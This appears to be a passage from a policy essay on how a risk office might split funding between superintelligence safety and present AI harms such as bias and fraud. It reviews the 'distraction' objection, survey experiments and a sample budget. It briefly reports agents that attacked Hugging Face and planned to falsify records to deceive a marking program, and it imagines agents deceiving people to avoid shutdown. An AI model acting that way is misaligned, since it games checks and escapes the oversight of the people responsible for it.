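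That cost depends partly on how much is already being spent. Suppose, with invented figures, that the world spends $500 million a year on making superintelligence safe and $50 million on preventing misuse, and that each doubling of a field's budget removes 1% of its expected loss. Another million would add 0.2% to the superintelligence budget or 2% to the misuse budget. It would prevent about 3,500 expected deaths if spent on superintelligence and about 570 if spent on misuse. Superintelligence still comes first, but only by a factor of 6, even though its expected loss is 60 times as large, because the misuse field has less funding. If doubling the superintelligence budget removed only 0.1% of the loss, the extra million would prevent about 350 expected deaths there, and misuse would come first.

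Hardly anyone has measured what extra work achieves. The study of 272 experts comes closest, because the experts also estimated the risks with cost-effective precautions in place. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that these precautions lowered the estimated chance of catastrophe for all 24 risks, but left five above 10%, including weapons and cyberattacks. The experts evidently think precautions help against misuse but don't expect them to be enough. However, their estimates are for a whole programme of precautions, and the office needs to know what the next million would add to existing programmes.

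## Dividing effort between superintelligence and present harms

Much of the harm AI does today fits neither entry in the risk office's register. Hiring software can turn down good candidates because of their race without being misused or superintelligent. Some critics think that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from bias, surveillance, fraud and job losses. If they are right, the office's expected-loss figures leave out the attention that its work on superintelligence takes from these harms.

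### The distraction objection

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies bias in AI, left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a scientific paper and later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute. Fakti's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue* reports her view that hypothetical scenarios about autonomous machines draw attention away from discrimination, opaque decisions and the power of a few companies, and that they serve those companies. Goodman (2026), in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, presents her argument that AI companies should face liability under existing laws but are instead engaged in "a ploy for regulatory capture", an attempt to make regulators serve the industry they oversee.

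Some critics object that talking about existential risks from AI draws attention away from its present harms. In 2023, *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replied by asking why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, said in a 2024 interview quoted by Swoboda and colleagues that concentrating on existential threats takes the focus away from "things that are really important right now".

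Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, raises a concern about fairness that would apply even if attention were unlimited. Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* quotes her concern that people who wait for a threat to everyone, including the most privileged, imply that harm to low-wage workers, women, Black people and disabled people doesn't matter yet. The office can partly address this by recording who bears each loss as well as its size.

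Other critics see little or no danger from superintelligence. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that after 60 years nobody has observed an AI that recursively improves itself or strategically works against its users, while job losses and concentrated power are plain to see. Its evidence stops at 2025, however, and in July 2026 the agents that attacked Hugging Face planned to falsify records to deceive a marking program, which is at least a partial example of what the paper said nobody had observed.

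Critics are right that companies can profit from frightening predictions, but that doesn't make the predictions false. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, objects to industry "prophets" who call superintelligence inevitable and claim that only they can keep people safe from it. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* complains that journalists treat anyone who works in the industry as an authority and leave its critics in a "sceptics box". Whether a company profits from a warning, though, depends on the remedy. Requiring a $50 million licence would protect large developers from small rivals, whereas banning superintelligence would stop large developers from building what they have promised their investors.

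### Four alleged effects

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the objection as a claim that discussion of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
- It lets technology executives dominate debates about policy while they argue for regulating themselves.
- It helps companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- It leads politicians to concentrate their proposals on future AI.

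The argument continues that if discussion of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today. Swoboda and colleagues find the claims "largely unsupported". Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear of existential risk. Executives in the tobacco and energy industries also influenced policy, usually by playing risks down, so AI executives probably owe their influence to wealth and power rather than to talk of existential risk. Google took its image generator offline in 2024 after it produced historically inaccurate pictures, which suggests that the company cared about present embarrassments. California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes the same year he vetoed the bill on the largest models.

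Google's response shows how a company handles a public scandal, but not what its lobbyists ask for in private. One of the paper's authors also works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. The evidence about politicians is out of date. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari, who said in November 2026 that the "top priority in Congress" must be to rein in the leading laboratories, pause advanced development and ban superintelligence. According to MDZ's *Por qué el discurso apocalíptico de la IA*, Gebru complains that the time between a company's technical announcement and a bill from Senator Sanders keeps shrinking. Some politicians now concentrate on future AI, but that doesn't show that they dropped anything else to do so.

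Even if all four effects were real, attention to one danger might increase attention to the other. But Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, someone worried about bias might want developers to clean their training data, while someone worried about losing control of AI might think that would achieve nothing.

### What happened when people read about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the objection in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Three groups read five headlines each, with short introductions. The first group's headlines warned of existential risk, the second's described immediate harms such as bias, and the third's praised the benefits of AI. A control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the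 style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the answers.

Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various harms. The second and third experiments also asked how likely each harm was within ten years and how large its impact would be. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if none were true, about three would pass the usual significance test by chance, so the last column of the table uses figures corrected for the number of tests.

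| Rating | Experiment | Effect of existential headlines | Clear after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm, 1 to 5 | First | +0.28 | Yes |
| Capability to cause existential harm, 1 to 5 | Third | +0.25 | Yes |
| Capability to cause existential harm, 1 to 10 | Third | +0.31 | No |
| Capability to cause immediate harm, 1 to 5 | First | +0.18 | Yes |
| Capability to cause immediate harm, 1 to 5 | Third | +0.12 | No |
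| Impact of immediate harm, 1 to 10 | Second | −0.42 | Narrowly not |
| Impact of immediate harm, 1 to 10 | Third | +0.11 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm, 1 to 10 | Second | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm, 1 to 10 | Third | +0.07 | No |

The fall of 0.42 is the only result in the table that supports the critics, and it did not recur. The third experiment was larger than the second and asked each participant to rate every statement instead of one chosen at random, so its result deserves more weight. In every group in the third experiment, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

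University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* quotes Gilardi's conclusion that public discussion "shouldn't be 'either-or'". That is sensible advice for a conversation, but a minister has to divide a limited budget among dangers that a participant could rate ten out of ten. The experiments measured reactions to five headlines, and years of news coverage may have a different effect. A commenter on *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* points out that the experiments also don't show whether concern about present harms reduces concern about extinction.

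In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes, and had 1,063 Americans choose among them. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages and picked the most and the least compelling. A typical participant therefore saw each message about three times.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst. According to the paper's abstract, existential risk came last in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it came fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24. Each theme had only three messages, so the wording of each one also matters. One unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health, and a better message about extinction might have done better than the three in the test.

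If people find extinction the least compelling reason to sign a petition or contact a politician, warnings about it are unlikely to distract them from their worries about work and children.

### What happened outside the surveys

Warnings about extinction first received wide coverage in the spring of 2023, so events later that year offer some evidence about policy and funding. President Biden's October executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. At the British government's AI summit in November, three of the four discussions about risk dealt mainly with catastrophic dangers, and the fourth covered democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers explained that countries could deal with many present harms through their own laws and existing international bodies.

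Google searches for most of the leading critics and organisations concerned with present harms stayed level or rose, and several critics gained Twitter followers faster than before. Funders also kept supporting them. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in 2023, an increase from $114,000 to about $443,000 a year.

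But ChatGPT had made every AI topic more popular, so these figures might have risen even more without the warnings. In a simple statistical model that tried to allow for this, there was no clear effect on most search topics, but interest in copyright fell. Foundations also take months to approve a grant, so the 2023 figures may be too early to show a change in priorities.

Many people who care about biased software don't believe in superintelligence at all, and they would regard any spending on it as a waste even if it took nothing from their own cause. Most people who care about habitats, by contrast, also believe in climate change. So it proves little to point out, as some people do, that environmentalists don't call climate change a distraction from habitat loss.

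### Budgets, legislators' time and lobbying

None of this evidence directly measures how governments divide their effort. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Hoes and Gilardi's results do not show what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

Suppose a parliamentary committee has time for four technology bills a year. If it adds a bill on superintelligence and drops one on hiring software, superintelligence has distracted it from a present harm, even though no voter has changed their mind. If it drops a bill on broadband instead, AI as a whole gets more attention and its present harms get no less. Finding out which happened would require comparing the committee's agenda before and after.

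Lobbying is harder to observe. ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* argues that companies can shape regulation without writing the rules, by influencing which risks get attention and whose expertise counts. A survey of the public would not detect this influence. The risk office can at least publish a list of its meetings with AI companies and what each company asked for, so that outsiders can compare the requests with the final rules.

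Arvind Narayanan, who doubts that anyone can forecast extinction, used to believe the distraction objection. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes his admission that he was wrong. He separates the opinions of individuals from the work of groups that try to influence policy, and says he hasn't seen distraction among those groups either. He thinks that since Biden's order, people worried about safety and people worried about ethics have often benefited from each other's work despite their reluctance to cooperate. His admission is some evidence against the objection because he once held it, but he was describing American politics before the calls for a ban in late 2026.

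Figures for private funding don't settle the matter. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute received over $600 million for work on existential risk. In November 2023, ten American foundations said they intended to give more than $200 million to work on present harms. These figures don't show that work on existential risk gets three times as much money, because one is what a single organisation received and the other is a promise with no timetable. We also don't know whether donors to either cause would otherwise have given to the other.

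*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a UK House of Lords committee considered apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyberattacks and disinformation. It also said that nobody could rule out a catastrophe and that early-warning indicators were lacking. That is a reason for the office to spend some money on superintelligence, if only to develop the indicators. Who sets the agenda also matters. The paper itself argues that debates in rich countries overlook harm elsewhere, and mentions the misinformation wars Kenya went through before large language models existed.

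### Whether one remedy could cover both

If messages about jobs persuade more people, campaigners worried about superintelligence could talk about jobs instead, as Trippenbach and colleagues recommend. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Yudkowsky's co-author on the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thinks this would backfire. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, published on the book's website, he argues that people notice when someone hides their real concern, and that politicians respond better to frankness than campaigners expect. His evidence comes from his own meetings with officials, some of whom were already worried. Trippenbach and colleagues studied the general public, so both could be right about their own audience.

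His main argument is that the measures that make sense against deepfakes, or even against terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons, are "quite different" from those that would stop a company building a superintelligence. He accepts that they overlap a little, but thinks the world is very unlikely to solve a problem as complicated as superintelligence by accident while working on something else. If Anyone Builds It's *Isn't the danger from smarter-than-human AI a distraction from other issues?* adds that he and Yudkowsky don't want anyone to ignore other problems. They think superintelligence needs special attention because companies are investing enormous sums in creating the danger, whereas nobody invests tens of billions of dollars in creating deadlier viruses.

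A reader can accept Soares's point about remedies without sharing his certainty about extinction. A rule requiring companies to label synthetic video would not slow the training of a more capable model. Likewise, a ban on superintelligence would leave existing hiring programs and voice-cloning tools in use.

Some work on present harms may still reduce the larger danger. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that today's AI can make other catastrophes more likely or harder to manage. For instance, disinformation might weaken a country's response to a pandemic. The paper proposes mechanisms but doesn't estimate their size. The office should ask for evidence on each step of such a chain before it credits a project with reducing existential risk as well as present harm. Otherwise, it could label almost any project as work on existential risk.

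### Sorting the measures

The office can reduce the conflict by choosing measures that serve both aims. It first has to find out which ones do.

| Measure | Helps with present harms? | Helps with superintelligence? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting of incidents | Yes, it reveals faults in systems already in use | Yes, it gives early warning of dangerous behaviour |
| Testing by outsiders | Yes, it finds errors and hidden failures | Yes, if the tests keep up with the systems |
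| Security at AI companies | Yes, criminals can't steal models and remove their safeguards | Yes, it makes holding a model back more effective |
| Liability for harm | Yes, victims can claim compensation | Partly, because nobody could pay for an extinction |
| Bias checks on hiring software | Yes | Hardly |
| Banks' checks on unusual payments | Yes | Hardly |
| Retraining for people who lose work | Yes | Only by slowing gradual disempowerment |
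| Research on controlling systems beyond human experts | Hardly | Yes |
| Limits on developing more powerful AI | Only for harm from future systems | Yes |

Existing laws cover several of these rows. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services agency and protects employees who raise concerns. Such a law could have helped with the Hugging Face attack, regardless of which register entry the attack belonged in. In September 2026, six technology companies signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is not legally binding, so the office shouldn't count it as outside testing until the auditors have published results.

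The European Union's AI Act addresses both concerns in one law. It sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, and developers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Separate duties cover high-risk uses such as hiring, credit and education. Companies that sell software for those uses will have to check the quality of their data, keep records and make human oversight possible. Because one set of duties depends on a model's power and the other on how a system is used, a small hiring program can count as high-risk, and a giant model can face strict duties before anyone uses it for hiring. The two sets of duties are compatible, but regulators may have to divide the same inspectors between them.

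Limits on development are aimed almost entirely at superintelligence. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban on developing it until scientists broadly agree that this would be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. This ban and the bill from Sanders and Casar would also delay job losses from future systems and any cures those systems might find.

Some people who otherwise disagree support liability. Gebru wants companies to answer for harm under existing law, and Aguirre, who fears superintelligence, wants strict liability for the most dangerous systems. Other measures reduce one problem but worsen another. A developer that reads its users' conversations to catch terrorists also increases surveillance. Licences that limit dangerous research to a few companies give those companies more of the power that Gebru and Whittaker criticise.

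A measure that serves both aims isn't automatically the best choice. Suppose three measures cost the same. Outside testing prevents 3 units of present harm and 3 units of expected loss from superintelligence. A fraud-warning service prevents 5 units of present harm, and research on control prevents 5 units of expected loss from superintelligence. If every unit counts equally, testing is the best choice because it prevents 6 units in total. But an official who thinks the superintelligence estimates should be halved would count only 4.5 units for testing and prefer the fraud-warning service, which still prevents 5.

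The estimates for present harms need work too. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) points out that AI already contributes to scams, blackmail and fake sexual images, but that there is limited systematic data on how often this happens and how badly it hurts people. A police count of 1,000 frauds involving AI would mean 5,000 actual frauds if one victim in five reports the crime, and 20,000 if one in twenty does. A survey of victims would cost little and could change the office's ranking.

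### The office's allocation

Suppose each doubling of the office's spending on a risk removes the same percentage of that risk's expected loss. The office then does best by spending in proportion to the expected losses, because the gain from spending the next million on a risk depends on that risk's expected loss divided by what the office already spends on it. On the office's figures, superintelligence would get 98% of the money and misuse 2%. On the sceptical colleague's figures, superintelligence would get 7%.

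If the office considers both views equally likely to be right, it can average the expected losses, which gives superintelligence 97% of the budget, or average the two budgets, which gives superintelligence 53%. Averaging the losses prevents more expected deaths if the assumptions hold. But if spending on superintelligence were a tenth as effective as spending on misuse, its share under that method would fall to 75%, and at a hundredth as effective it would fall to 23%. The office has almost no evidence about effectiveness, so it shouldn't use this formula to set the whole budget.

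With an invented budget of 10 million for next year, a reasonable division would be:

- **5 million for measures that serve both aims.** Most of this pays for people who can test AI systems, and the rest for incident reports and security inspections.
- **2 million for present harms alone.** This covers fraud warnings, checks on software that ministries use to hire staff or assess benefits, and the survey of victims.
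- **2 million for superintelligence alone.** This covers research on control and preparations for an international agreement, including how inspectors would verify it.
- **1 million in reserve.** The office spends it during the year if the evidence changes.

Of the 9 million the office commits at the start, 5 million helps with both present harms and superintelligence, 2 million helps only with present harms, and 2 million helps only with superintelligence. A sceptic about superintelligence would consider the last 2 million wasted, while someone mainly worried about extinction would consider the 2 million spent only on present harms wasted. Neither would choose this budget if deciding alone, but each could defend 7 million of it.

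Few people can do research on superintelligence yet, so the office couldn't usefully spend much more on it. That is why the amount for superintelligence alone may look small beside an expected loss of 120 million lives. Cutting that amount to zero would be worse, because police forces, banks and consumer regulators already work on fraud, while perhaps nobody else in the government is preparing for an agreement that could take years to negotiate. If other departments neglected biased software in the same way, the office should move money to that problem.

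### Events that should change the allocation

The office should decide in advance what would change its mind. Otherwise it will probably move money after whichever story frightened ministers most.

| Event | Change |
|---|---|
| Independent figures show that AI research has begun to sustain its own acceleration | Spend the reserve on superintelligence and bring forward work on an agreement |
| Outside testers find agents that deceive people to avoid a shutdown | Spend the reserve on testing and research on control |
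| A new laboratory trial finds that AI greatly helps novices | Spend the reserve on preventing biological misuse |
| The survey finds far more fraud than police records suggest | Spend the reserve on present harms |
| The leading countries agree to limit development | Move money from preparing an agreement to inspecting compliance |
| Two years of outside tests show little progress on long, independent jobs | Move 1 million from superintelligence to present harms |

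A company's own announcement shouldn't trigger any of these changes until an outsider has checked it. This addresses Gebru's complaint that politicians make decisions from press releases. Checking doesn't always take long. The organisations behind Lean certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis a day after its release. A claim about faster research would take longer to check because the office would need the company's internal records, so it should negotiate access to them in advance.
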